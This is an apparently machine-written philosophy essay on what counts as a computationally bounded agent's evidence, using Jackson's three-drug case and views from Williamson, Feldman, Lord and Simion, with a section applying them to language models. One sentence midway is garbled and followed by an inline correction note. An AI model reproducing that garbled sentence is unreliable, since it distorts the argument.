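# What counts as available evidence for a computationally bounded agent

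## What an agent ought to do given its evidence

In ethics and decision theory, an agent's evidence is the information that bears on what the agent should believe. Many moral theories hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of its evidence. These theories assume there is a fact about which evidence the agent has. That fact would be easy to state for a reasoner with perfect memory, unlimited powers of calculation and nothing left to look up. Real agents are computationally bounded, which means they have limited time, memory and methods of calculation. At almost any moment, they could recall, work out, look up or ask for more information. A doctor may be unable to recall an article she read as a student, and an AI model may have access to a file it has not opened. Whether such information counts as the agent's evidence can change what the agent ought to do.

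### Three senses of "ought"

Philosophers usually study the link between evidence and action through medical examples. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) describes a patient who will soon die without treatment. His doctor weighs her evidence carefully and concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Which treatment ought she to give?

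The objective ought depends on all the facts, known or unknown, and it favours B. The belief-relative ought depends on what the agent believes, and it favours A. The evidence-relative ought depends on the evidence the agent has. It also favours A here, because the doctor's beliefs fit her evidence. The belief-relative and evidence-relative oughts can differ when an agent handles its evidence badly. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, someone notices that a baby's candy is labelled "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" but fails to infer that the baby is in danger. Leaving the baby its candy is fine relative to that person's beliefs but wrong relative to the evidence.

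Most participants in the debate think it is not enough to distinguish senses of "ought", because a person deciding what to do needs a single answer. Kiesewetter argues that Jill can consistently believe that she ought to give a drug relative to one body of information and ought not to relative to another, but she cannot rationally intend both to give it and not to give it. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, adds that asking what one ought to do "all things considered" does not help if that phrase also has an objective and a subjective sense, since one must then choose between those senses. Objectivism is the view that the ought that settles deliberation depends on all the facts. G. E. Moore held this view, as did J. J. Thomson for most of her career. Perspectivism is the view that this ought depends on the agent's epistemic situation.

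Perspectivists have good reason to base obligation on an agent's evidence rather than her beliefs. Kiesewetter observes that if obligation depended on belief, a person could escape an obligation by declining to believe an inconvenient truth for which she had overwhelming evidence. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, criticises a version of the belief-based view on which an act is right whenever the agent believes that it best suits the situation. That version would make vile acts right for anyone with vile enough convictions, and an agent with no opinion would have no obligations.

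### Jill's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the most influential case in this debate in 1991. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Some numbers, chosen only for illustration, show how the evidence-relative verdict works. Let relief from A be worth 80 and treat it as certain. Let a full cure be worth 100 and John's death −1000, and let B and C be equally likely to be the cure. The expected value of a drug is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

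- Drug A: 80
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450
- Drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450

Jill ought to give drug A, although she is certain that it is not the best of the three. A rule to do whatever is most likely to be best would exclude A and leave her to choose at random between B and C. Zimmerman makes the same point with a doctor hurrying to a patient. She can take a road that takes 30 minutes or gamble on one of two others, one of which takes 25 minutes and the other two hours. Zimmerman does not commit himself to expected value as the final measure of a good bet, but the 30-minute road and drug A are the better bets on any sensible measure.

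If Jill also learns that C is the cure, C scores 100, A still scores 80 and B scores −1000, so she ought to give C, even though the drugs and the patient are the same as before. If she had only a vague feeling that C was the cure, she ought still to give A. C scores higher than A only when 100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) is greater than 80, where *p* is the probability that C is the cure, so *p* must be above about 0.98.

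### Four places for the deciding fact

In Jackson's case nothing within Jill's reach would tell her which drug is the cure. Suppose instead that something would.

In the first version, she has stored in her memory a trial report in which C cured patients and B killed them. She would recognise it if someone showed it to her, but it does not come to mind today. In the second, her notes on the two drugs entail that C is the cure, but working this out would take far longer than she has. In the third, a handbook on the shelf behind her has an entry on each drug, but she has not opened it. In the fourth, a colleague down the corridor knows and would tell her if she asked.

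Jill can't name the cure when she chooses in any of these versions. She ought to give C if her evidence includes the deciding fact, and A if it doesn't. The answer may differ between versions, in which case we would want to know why it matters whether the fact is on a shelf or in her memory.

The standard formulations of perspectivism do not settle this. Kiesewetter takes the available evidence to be the facts a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities appropriately. That plausibly includes facts in plain view, but it is hard to say whether a doctor who uses her capacities appropriately would remember the trial report. Fox uses an intuitive notion, on which a fact is clearly unavailable when the agent neither knows it nor is in a position to know it or justifiably believe it. In *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, McHugh and Way list several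 candidates for an agent's epistemic position, including what it knows, what it is in a position to know and what it reasonably believes, but do not choose among them because their argument does not need it. Zimmerman, in a footnote, calls the meaning of "available" a very important question but does not pursue it. Rival accounts of having evidence imply different answers about the four versions.

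Which drug Jill ought to give is a separate question from whether she ought to find out more first. With the numbers above, learning which drug is the cure would raise the expected result from 80 to 100, so finding out is worth up to 20 points of delay or trouble. That may be an excellent reason to open the handbook, but it does not show that the unread entry is already part of her evidence. Zimmerman makes a similar distinction for the driver, who may have had an obligation to find out earlier where the roadworks were. Even if she failed to do so, she ought to take the 30-minute road given the evidence now available to her.

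### Probability, credence and logical omniscience

The 0.5 in Jill's calculation is an evidential probability, a measure of how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. A reviewer of Zimmerman's later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a coin toss. Given the evidence people normally have before a toss, the probability of heads is one half, which is also how confident it would be rational for someone with that evidence to be. Credence is the confidence an agent actually has, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Jill has a groundless hunch about B, her credence that B is the cure may be 0.9 while its evidential probability stays at 0.5. What she ought to do, in the evidence-relative sense, depends on the evidential probability rather than her credence.

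Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent is certain of every logical truth and respects every logical consequence of what it believes. Standard probability theory builds this in, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 and never gives a claim a higher probability than anything that follows from it. In the second version of Jill's case, her notes entail that C is the cure, so the probability of that claim given the notes is 1, even if nobody ever does the calculation. Yet Jill's credence is 0.5, which is quite reasonable. It is disputed whether the theory or Jill is at fault.

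Evidential probability also helps with a puzzle about the phrase "given her evidence". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* questions whether anyone can say what a person ought to do "given only" some limited set of facts. Whether a promise binds depends on whether it was extracted by force, so there seems to be no answer to what one ought to do given only that one promised. Jill's calculation, however, takes account of the facts she lacks by giving each possibility a weight, and the possibility of John's death makes up almost all of the case against B and C. The puzzle remains when the evidence fixes no weights.

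### Weights, context window and tools

The four versions have close counterparts in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a first round of training brings these probabilities close to the patterns in a large body of text, and how developers can then use people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust it further.

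Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that turn incoming text into probabilities. The weights hold whatever the model retains from its training text, and they normally stay fixed while it answers a question. The context window is the text the model takes as input while it produces an answer, including the user's question, any attached documents and what the model has written so far. Tools are outside programs, such as a search engine, a file reader or a calculator, that a model can run by writing a request. The result comes back as text in the context window.

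| Version | Where the deciding fact is for Jill | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | In a report she read and cannot bring to mind | In the weights, though the question as worded does not draw it out |
| Calculation | In her notes, as a remote consequence | In the context window, as a remote consequence of the text there |
| Book | On the shelf, unopened | In a file or web page that a tool could fetch |
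| Colleague | In someone else's head | With a person or another AI system that the model could message |

The match is inexact in places. A model often works through a long calculation by writing out the steps, so the calculation itself adds text to the context window. It is also unclear whether information in the weights resembles a person's memory at all. Hofweber and colleagues point out that one can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. On their account, a model trained only to predict text has no internal states that, like beliefs, are correct if true and incorrect if false, but further training that rewards truthful answers can give it some. So information does not count as an agent's evidence merely because the agent stores it.

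### The objectivist's reply

An objectivist will think that Jill's evidence doesn't affect what she ought to do. C is the cure, so she ought to give C in all four versions, and in Jackson's original case too if C is the cure there. Where the information is located affects only whether she deserves blame. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* defends this separation of wrongness from blame with a case in which Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence suggests that the switch is harmless, but flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. For the objectivist, Chen acts wrongly if she flips it but deserves no blame. She would even deserve blame for not flipping it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help Gomez when helping would harm or inconvenience no one.

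Separating wrongness from blame works well for Chen, who does not know she is doing anything wrong. Jill's original case is harder, because she knows that A is not the objectively best drug. If she is an objectivist, she can conclude that she ought not to give A. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Kiesewetter argues that a rational objectivist in Jill's place must therefore rule out A and treat John's skin complaint at a 50 percent risk of killing him, and regards this argument as decisive. In the numbers used above, Jill would exchange 80 for −450.

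Jill's case is not quite decisive against objectivism, because an objectivist can deny that knowingly doing what one ought not to do is always irrational. McHugh and Way report that Graham and others deny this, arguing that a lesser wrong can be the only way to avoid risking a far worse one. McHugh and Way answer that people do not reason like this. Someone in Jill's position would naturally think that she ought to give A, the safe drug, because it is the only way to avoid a terrible risk. Their deeper worry is that the objective ought was supposed to be of central concern in ethics, which is harder to explain if a sensible person may knowingly go against it. Andrić (2013) examines eight strategies by which objective consequentialists, who judge acts by their actual results, might endorse giving the safe drug without calling it right.

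Graham has a further reply to the charge that objectivism cannot guide anyone. A person who cares only about her own well-being, and who thinks well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, can apply that theory under uncertainty by using it to score the possible outcomes and then using those scores in a reasonable decision theory. A conscientious person could do the same with an objective moral theory. To the objection that she is then relying on two theories, Graham answers that applying any moral theory takes at least some logic, and asks why decision theory should be less respectable. Fox responds with a much weaker premise, that a normative theory can sometimes correctly guide action, and argues that objectivism rules out even that. However, the argument assumes that objectivism about action implies objectivism about belief, and an objectivist who thinks evidence determines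 what one ought to believe could reject that assumption.

Graham's reply seems to me-free reading to rescue guidance, but at a price that matters for the four versions.

*[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "Graham's reply does rescue guidance, but at a price that matters for the four versions."]*

A theory of decision needs probabilities, and Jill's probabilities depend on whether the forgotten trial report, the unfinished calculation or the unopened handbook counts as part of her evidence. The objectivist who recommends A as the rational choice has to settle that too, as a question about rationality instead of obligation. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) questions whether much separates the two camps. On its account, a conscientious person ultimately cares about how good or bad the options objectively are, but properly settles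 her deliberation by the evidence-relative ought because that gives her the best prospect of achieving what matters. If this is right, both camps need an account of what evidence an agent has.

Objectivists have a stronger argument from advice. Suppose the colleague comes in and tells Jill, "You ought to give C." That seems true, and it seems to answer the question Jill was asking, yet on the evidence she had when she asked it, she ought to give A. Kiesewetter's solution is that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence available when she acts. By then Jill will have heard what the colleague knows, so the advice is true. This also explains why Jill should say that she does not yet know what she ought to do if she knows that someone in the room can identify the cure. If the colleague is out of earshot, Kiesewetter accepts that Jill ought to give A. If she hears the advice and distrusts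 it without good reason, she ought to give C, because she is failing to use evidence that is available to her. If her distrust is justified, she ought to give A.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related problem for Zimmerman's view that an agent's obligations depend on her justified credences. On this view, even a trusted adviser who perversely recommends the disastrous option would be speaking the truth, because hearing the advice would justify the agent in expecting that option to be best. The reviewer finds it more natural to think that people seek advice to discover obligations they already have. How serious this problem is for perspectivism depends on how much counts as evidence. If Jill's evidence is only what she has taken in, a trusted colleague's lie about the drugs can make it true that she ought to give the lethal one, but if her evidence includes the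 entry in the unopened handbook, that entry can outweigh the lie.

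## The view that evidence is what the agent now knows or has in mind

On the narrowest account of evidence, Jill's evidence contains only what she already knows, or only what she has in mind at the moment. It excludes the handbook entry and any other fact she has yet to read, work out or hear. This fits the reason for preferring evidence to facts, which is that Jill has to choose with the information she has. An entry she has not read can't help her tell B from C. If her obligation depended on the entry, she could meet that obligation only by guessing and risking John's life.

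### Evidence as knowledge

The best-known version identifies a person's evidence with everything that person knows. Timothy Williamson set out this equation in his 2000 book *Knowledge and its Limits* and defends it in *E = K, but what about R?* by appeal to the roles evidence plays. Evidence rules out hypotheses inconsistent with it, good explanations explain it, and people hold it fixed when they work out how probable a hypothesis is. The fact that a glove lay beside the body can play these roles, but the glove itself cannot, so evidence consists of propositions, which are things that can be true or false. These propositions must be true, because false evidence could rule out a true hypothesis, and the agent must have access to them. Williamson takes knowledge to be the obvious form of access.

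The evidential probability of a hypothesis *h* is then P(*h* | *K*), where *K* is the conjunction of everything the agent knows. This probability can be high even when *h* is false. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, detectives who know where her fingerprints were and what the witnesses said have true evidence that makes her guilt very probable.

In one of Williamson's examples, someone picks a whole number at random from 1 to 100. An agent learns that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 numbers, 25 of them odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. If the agent had learned instead that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50, the probability would again be 25/26. But an agent who knows both facts can conclude that the number is 50, and the probability that it is odd drops to 0. Williamson uses the example against the habit of thinking that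 pieces of evidence simply add up. It also shows how much forgetting a single fact can matter, since an agent who learned both facts and forgot one ought to be almost certain that the number is odd, even though the two facts together rule that out.

Others argue for the same equation, or part of it, on different grounds. *Evidence and Inference* derives it from the premise that evidence is whatever allows us to extend our knowledge by inference. Littlejohn (2017), in *How and Why Knowledge is First*, starts from the reasons for which people act. If Jill's reason for choosing A was that A is safe, she chose it because A is safe, and that explanation is true only if A is safe. Littlejohn argues that a fact can be someone's reason only once she knows it, and that perceiving it is not enough.

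Williamson argues that even a narrow view doesn't guarantee that agents can identify their own evidence. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra thinks he knows that he saw a zebra, so he is wrong about what his evidence includes. Memory creates a similar problem. A person who tries to recall a fact for five minutes and then gives up can't tell, while she is trying, whether she knows it. Williamson replies that rival accounts do no better, since people are often less sure of their passing thoughts than of the objects around them. That is a fair answer to rivals, but it weakens the argument from guidance, because Jill may be unable to tell which drug her own evidence supports.

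### Evidence as what is in mind

Richard Feldman's paper "Having Evidence" (1988) gives an even narrower account. According to Perrine's *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018), Feldman starts with all the information stored in a person's mind and counts an item as evidence she possesses only if it is both acceptable and available. The acceptability condition excludes groundless beliefs. It reflects a point that *What Does It Take to 'Have' a Reason?* (2009) calls a truism, that adopting an unjustified belief does not improve one's evidence for its consequences. The availability condition is much more demanding, because Feldman holds that an item is available only while the person is thinking of it.

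The case for so strict a condition rests on memories that are very hard to retrieve. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a memory trace of rain on one day when she was three, but only years of training and therapy would bring it to mind. She does not seem to have good evidence yet about that day's weather. Some of her stored information must therefore fall outside her evidence, and counting only what she is now thinking of draws a sharp boundary.

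Limiting evidence to what the agent is now thinking about excludes too much. Perrine points out that people know their age and whether they have siblings even in dreamless sleep. Feldman holds that knowledge requires justification and that justification depends on the evidence a person has, so on his account people would lose most of this knowledge whenever they stopped thinking about it. He could say that the sleeper has only "dispositional" knowledge. Perrine answers that if this isn't really knowledge, the problem remains, and if it is, then knowledge does not require justification. The consequences for action are worse, since a doctor who knows that her patient is allergic to penicillin but is thinking only about the dose would have no evidence of the allergy as she writes the prescription.

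Kevin McCain proposes a middle position, on which stored information is available if the person is disposed to bring it to mind when she reflects on the question at hand. Perrine objects with the case of a prejudiced researcher who can summarise his own careful studies on request, but thinks only of his prejudices when he considers the question those studies answer. The studies are surely part of his evidence. Changing the test to what a person *could* bring to mind by reflecting fails for Hal, whose disabilities prevent him from following a train of thought. Hal still knows where his sister lives, and he remembers his visits to her when asked. What people can recall depends on the prompt, and no simple test of reflection captures that.

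### Reasons to act now and reasons to act later

Zimmerman holds that an agent's obligations depend on the evidence it has at the time. On a strict reading, this means evidence the agent has already availed itself of, not evidence it could obtain. But Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, finds it unclear what Zimmerman counts as evidence. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, agrees that present evidence limits what an agent ought to do now, but argues that Zimmerman is wrong to apply the same limit to what an agent ought to do later.

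Obligations often exist before the time comes to fulfil them. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday has, from Monday onwards, a reason to help on Friday and a reason not to leave town before then. Kiesewetter therefore sets different conditions on reasons for immediate and for later action:

- A fact is a reason for an agent to do something now only if the agent's present evidence includes it.
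- A fact is already a reason for an agent to do something later only if the agent's evidence at that later time would include it, supposing that in the meantime the agent did everything it had decisive reason to do.

A decisive reason is one strong enough to settle what the agent ought to do.

Suppose that Jill must treat John tomorrow afternoon, and that this evening she thinks there is an even chance that the journals in the library identify the cure. With the values used earlier, reading them would raise the expected result from 80 to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. If the harm of losing a night's sleep is less than 10, her present evidence supports reading them. Now suppose that the journals identify C as the cure. If she read them as she ought to, her evidence tomorrow would include that fact. So it is already true this evening that she ought to give C tomorrow, although she doesn't know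 it yet. If the journals contain nothing useful, she ought to give A tomorrow.

This is why looking for evidence feels like finding out what one ought to do. By reading, Jill discovers an answer that was already correct. If her obligation for tomorrow depended on what she knows this evening, the answer would be A whatever the journals contained, and reading them would only replace one obligation with another.

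The account seems to lead to a regress, because what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on what she ought to do tonight. Kiesewetter answers that the regress ends in the present. Whether she ought to start reading now depends on the evidence she has now, since she has no time to gather more first. Under the same restriction, if a former colleague has discovered the cure but Jill has no reason to ring him, his discovery does not affect what she ought to do.

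The same condition explains why a colleague's advice to give C can be true, since Jill will act after hearing it. Zimmerman's later work explains this differently. On his reading, when Jill asks a colleague what she ought to do, she is asking what she would be obliged to do later if *both* of them did as they ought until then. Kiesewetter replies with a case in which the colleague knows which drug is the cure but just shrugs. If both had done as they ought, he would have told her and she would have to give B or C. On Zimmerman's reading, Jill could therefore conclude that A is definitely wrong, yet a conscientious doctor with a silent colleague gives A. Kiesewetter's own condition avoids this because it depends only on what Jill ought to do in the meantime.

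The account has an odd consequence, which Kiesewetter accepts. A colleague who knows that C is the cure but refuses to share the information could truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter thinks this sounds wrong because listeners assume that speakers base such remarks on the best information they can offer. He also concedes that a colleague who shares what he knows is not, strictly, helping Jill reach a true answer about her obligation, since she could have reached a different true answer without him. The colleague is helping her cure John, which she also cares about. The account therefore explains why advice is true better than why people ask for it.

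### Forgotten evidence

Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) raises a problem for any view that ties justification to what is now in a person's mind. In Goldman's example, Sally once read about the health benefits of broccoli in a reputable newspaper. She still believes in them, but she has forgotten where she learned of them and has come across no other evidence. Goldman holds that her belief is still justified, and that she knows it if it is true, even though she no longer has her original evidence.

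The case is fairly easy for Williamson's version. If Sally knows that broccoli is healthy, that fact is itself part of her evidence, and she can act on it when she plans dinner. But she has lost the means to reassess it. If she later reads about a study that found no benefit, she can't compare it with the research behind the newspaper article.

Feldman's version needs further defence. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) deny that problems of this kind seriously threaten their general position. One reply is that Sally does have present evidence, including the vividness of her recollection, her feeling of confidence and readily retrievable information about how reliable her memory usually is. Goldman responds with a case in which Sally got the belief from a disreputable paper and then forgot that too. Her present state of mind could be exactly the same, but Goldman thinks her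 belief is now less justified. A defender of the narrow view can answer that Sally is equally justified in both cases but has knowledge only in the first.

That answer is a problem for anyone who equates evidence with knowledge, because the two Sallys then have different evidence and cannot tell. The difference hardly matters at dinner, since each has good grounds to think that broccoli is healthy. It would matter for Jill if she remembered that C is the cure but not where she learned it. If she knows it, its evidential probability is 1 and she ought to give C. If she got it from an unreliable leaflet, so that her general trust in her memory gives it a probability of only 0.95, the expected value of C is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45 and she ought to give A. Whether she ought to take the safe option would then depend on a difference she has no way to detect.

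### Choosing not to know

If obligations depend on the evidence an agent has, it seems that an agent can escape an obligation by staying ignorant. Jill goes to bed instead of reading the journals, and by morning it is too late to look anything up. She now ought to give A, but if she had read the journals, she would have had to give C.

Kiesewetter's account does imply that Jill's obligation changes overnight, but it also implies that she has already failed. In the evening she ought to have read the journals, and it was true then that she ought to give C the next day. Similarly, someone who promises to help a friend on Friday but leaves town on Tuesday cannot help when Friday comes. If people are obliged to do only what they can do, she has no obligation on Friday to help, but she has still wronged her friend. Giving A is the safest option Jill has left, and it would be perverse to make her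 gamble with John's life because she was lazy the night before.

The reply works only if her evidence at the time supported searching. Someone who tells her staff never to report problems may go for months without any particular sign that she should investigate. Proponents of the narrow view can still fault her for giving the order if she knew what it was likely to hide, but they can't also fault her for failing to investigate during those months.

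### Carelessness

Some agents fail to notice facts without ever deciding to avoid them. Williamson describes a man on a hiring committee who carefully reads the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender and skims the rest. Everything he comes to believe may be true and well founded, and so count as knowledge. With many good applicants, his evidence will probably favour someone from the group whose CVs he read carefully, and he votes for that person.

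Williamson separates the quality of a person's evidence from the quality of the dispositions that produced it. A good cognitive system gathers knowledge as well as avoiding error, and the committee member's was not open enough to the other CVs. How much knowledge he ought to gather depends partly on practical matters. A secretary who leafs through the same CVs just as unevenly, but has no say in the appointment, is not negligent. Even the committee member could have corrected his lapse before the vote by going back and reading every CV carefully.

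A defender of the narrow view can therefore criticise the man for more than a bad habit. He could have read on before voting, and if he knew that he had skimmed half the CVs, the evidence he already had supported doing so. This reply fails when a careless agent has no hint that anything is missing. Suppose that Jill looks at a warning printed on the drug packet in front of her without taking it in. She does not know its content, so that content is not part of her evidence if, as Williamson holds, evidence is knowledge. Kiesewetter describes available evidence as what a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities appropriately, which plausibly includes the warning. His conditions on reasons can work with either account of evidence, but the wider one looks better in this case.

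### The four versions of Jill's case

The handbook and the colleague are the easy cases. If Jill must act immediately, she ought to give A. If she has time to open the handbook and her evidence makes that worthwhile, she ought to open it, and it is already true that she ought to give C afterwards. The same holds for the colleague if he would answer her. If he would refuse, or if Jill has good reason to think the handbook useless and so no reason to open it, she ought to give A.

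The narrow views differ on the forgotten trial report. Jill is not thinking of it, and reflecting on the drugs does not bring it to mind, so on Feldman's and McCain's accounts she ought to give A. On Williamson's equation of evidence with knowledge, what she ought to do depends on whether she still knows what the report found. People do say "I knew that, I just couldn't think of it", and Jill would recognise the report if she saw it. But if that is enough for knowledge, she ought to give C even though she has no idea that C is the cure. The narrow view was meant to avoid obligations of this kind, so its defenders would do better to count as evidence only the knowledge that the agent can use when she acts.

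The calculation is harder for this view to handle, because narrowing the evidence does not help. Even if Jill's evidence includes only what she knows, it includes her notes, so on the standard theory the claim that C is the cure still has probability 1 and she ought to give C. Littlejohn raises a similar case against Zimmerman. A doctor has the same three kinds of drug to choose from as Jill, but her old statistics professor will name the cure if she correctly works out the chance that a defective widget came from the second of two factories. If she gets it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. The first factory supplies 40 percent of the widgets and has a defect rate of 3 percent, while the second supplies 60 percent and has a defect rate of 6 percent. She guesses 75 percent, which is correct, since 0.036 ÷ (0.012 + 0.036) = 0.75, so everything she needs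 to identify the cure is in her evidence. Littlejohn, who says he is not especially good at mathematics, thinks that a doctor like him ought still to give the safe drug.

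## The view that evidence includes what the agent is in a position to know

On the accessibility view, an agent's evidence includes both what she knows and what she is in a position to know, which is whatever she could know just by attending to it or taking it in, without further inquiry. Jill's evidence therefore includes the warning on the packet, which she looked at without taking in, but not the entry in the closed handbook. If her evidence were only what she knows, it would exclude the warning, and many philosophers find that too lenient.

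Some versions are much wider. Fassio, in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*, groups all the versions as "potential perspectivism", the view that what an agent ought to do depends on facts she could access, even if she hasn't yet. Joseph Raz rules out only facts that the person cannot know. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her later work, asks whether a human being could have known at the time what the person ought to do. Conditions this loose make sense of advice and research, since Jill can then discover an obligation she already has. But they may also count the unopened handbook as evidence, and then Jill ought to give C before she has any idea that C is the cure. John Gibbons, Errol Lord and Mona Simion set stricter limits on which facts count.

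### Facts in plain view

In *Access Externalism*, Gibbons (2006) describes going downstairs to make an omelette with cream cheese, having checked the night before that he had the ingredients. He doesn't notice a note reading "We're out of cream cheese" on the fridge door, where his household always leaves such notes. Gibbons thinks he should have known better, so he is not justified in believing that he will have cream cheese for breakfast. His belief would have been justified if Sunny, who wrote the note, had absent-mindedly taken it to her studio, even though his state of mind is the same in both versions. Gibbons suggests that readers who disagree imagine enlarging the note until it is a billboard in bright lights. He expects them to agree, at some size, that he should have noticed it.

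In *Gibbons on Epistemic Internalism*, Moon (2010) argues that these stories do not support Gibbons's conclusion. Gibbons, in *Missing the Obvious*, takes Moon to be asking where the intuition comes from. Readers may be reacting to Gibbons's carelessness in the stories. In the original article, Gibbons partly answers this by arguing that one lapse tells us nothing about a person's habits or character, so the criticism must be aimed at the belief. But people also criticise single careless acts, and a reader could think Gibbons looked carelessly without thinking the note was already part of his evidence.

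Lord's best-known example concerns action as well as belief. A father is reading a magazine when his wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that her schedule has changed and he must collect their son from school. He is too absorbed to take it in and doesn't collect the boy on time. Nothing the father believes or remembers suggests that he should go, but Lord holds that he ought to. Silva (2020), in *Possessing Reasons*, sets out the definition behind this verdict. Lord divides the conditions for knowing a fact into personal ones (believing it, and believing it for the right reasons) and impersonal ones (all the rest, such as its being true). Someone is in a position to know a fact when the impersonal conditions hold, as they do for the father as soon as his wife has spoken.

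The example supports Lord's account well at breakfast but less well in the afternoon. If the husband never took in his wife's words, no amount of attention will bring them back by the time school ends, so he is no longer in a position to know what she told him. Lord's account can then explain what he did wrong at the school gate only by appealing to what happened that morning, just as the narrow view has to appeal to the earlier choice of a doctor who went to bed instead of reading.

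Lord's condition also requires truth, since nobody can know a falsehood. Schroeder (2019), in *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know*, objects that two people with the same past and the same kind of surroundings can then differ in what it is rational for them to do just because one of them has a single false belief. Bernie reasonably believes that his glass contains gin and tonic, but it contains petrol. Lord replies that Bernie and a twin with real gin both know how the drink looks, which gives them equally good reason to take a sip. Schroeder answers that the look of a drink is a far weaker reason than its being gin, and that the twins could differ over a fact neither had even considered. The objection is weaker in Jill's case. Even if the warning is a misprint, the packet does carry those words, and that fact supports the same choice of drug as an accurate warning would.

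### Simion's definition and its limits

Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, gives the most exact version of the view. A fact *e* is evidence for a claim *p* for an agent if and only if

- the agent is in a position to know *e*, and
- P(*p* | *e*) > P(*p*), so that *p* is more probable given *e* than it is without it.

Simion defines P as the probability on the agent's total body of evidence. Taken literally, this means no fact could be evidence, because if *e* already belongs to the total, its probability is 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. So P has to be the probability on the agent's evidence other than *e*.

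Suppose that, without the warning, the probability that C is the cure is 0.5. Suppose also that the packet would carry this warning with probability 0.99 if C is the cure and 0.01 if B is. Given the warning, the probability that C is the cure is 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99. The expected value of C is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89, which is higher than the 80 for drug A. On Simion's account, the warning is evidence for Jill whether or not she takes it in, and she ought to give C.

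According to Simion, whether someone is in a position to know a fact depends on whether it is easily available to the abilities she uses to gain knowledge. Availability is limited first by the kind of fact. One person can't easily detect another's secret decision to put a table in the next room. An adult can tell from a car in the driveway that its owner is home, but the car is not evidence of this for Simion's three-year-old son, who cannot yet make the connection. Availability is also limited by quantity, because nobody can process everything in her visual field at once. Finally, it is limited by the environment. People are supposed to read the newspaper on the table but not a letter under the doormat, because they can't read everything and a newspaper is a more likely place to find written information.

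Simion applies these limits to the type of thinker an agent is. If they depended on what each individual could do, a man too prejudiced to believe women would have no evidence from anything women told him. Other people with the same cognitive architecture can believe women, so he ought to as well. The type therefore depends on stable features, namely cognitive architecture and inherent physical and social limitations, and not on biases, wishes or earlier beliefs. Gibbons agrees that a person who can't face an unpleasant fact may still be in a position to know it, whereas Williamson requires that no obstacle block the person's path to knowing it.

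Being in a position to know differs from being in a position to *come* to know. Jill is in a position to know something if she needs only to take in and process what is before her, but she is only in a position to come to know it if she must first turn round, walk to another room or telephone someone. Philosophers draw this line in slightly different places. Gibbons counts the colour of the walls as something a person is in a position to know before she looks up, because looking up does not "significantly" change her epistemic situation. Simion excludes whatever a person must open her eyes to see. Lord, according to Fassio, is sympathetic to counting the wall colour for someone who walks into a strange room with her eyes shut.

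On any of these versions, the unopened handbook and the silent colleague fall outside Jill's evidence. It is less clear whether her forgotten trial report does. Simion excludes mental states buried too deep to reach, but Jill's memory may be one that a typical doctor in her place could recover. In a second omelette story, Gibbons finds in the evening that there is no cream cheese and has forgotten this by morning. He thinks he should still know better. A consequence of Jill's notes that would take a week to derive is not easily available to anyone of her type. This gives Simion a reason to exclude it, which she would not have if she equated evidence with knowledge. But Simion's second condition relies on ordinary probability, which gives that consequence probability 1 once the notes are part of the evidence.

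### The type of thinker when the thinker is an AI model

Simion admits it is hard to say exactly which type a thinker belongs to. For people the difficulty is mild, because human memory and attention vary within limits that nobody can change at will. But an AI model's limits can change from one task to the next. Suppose a model is checking a long contract, and its operator has capped the number of tokens it can write before it answers. The model would need twice that many tokens to work out that two clauses together cancel a guarantee. The operator could double the cap by changing one setting.

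If the type is the general design of the network, the cancelled guarantee may count as the model's evidence, because the same design with a larger allowance could find it, but that does not help a model that has to answer now. If the type is the whole system as the operator has set it up, the guarantee does not count, but the operator can then shrink the model's evidence by lowering the cap. If the type is the model with its particular trained weights, a model that learned in training to disregard complaints in poor English would get no evidence from them. Simion does not accept that excuse from the prejudiced man.

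A reasonable compromise is to judge what a model is in a position to know by holding fixed the resources that it has when it must act and that it cannot increase, while ignoring any habits of neglect it learned in training. The contract checker is then not at fault for missing the guarantee, though its operator may be at fault for setting the cap so low. The model that skips badly written complaints has evidence it fails to use, because a model with the same resources but without that habit would take them in. The compromise still leaves much to judgement. For people, Simion can appeal to a rough difference between architecture and acquired bias. But a model acquires both its ability to read French and its blind spots through training, in the same set of weights, so how it acquired a feature doesn't show whether that feature belongs to its type.

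### Facts that an agent can reach only one at a time

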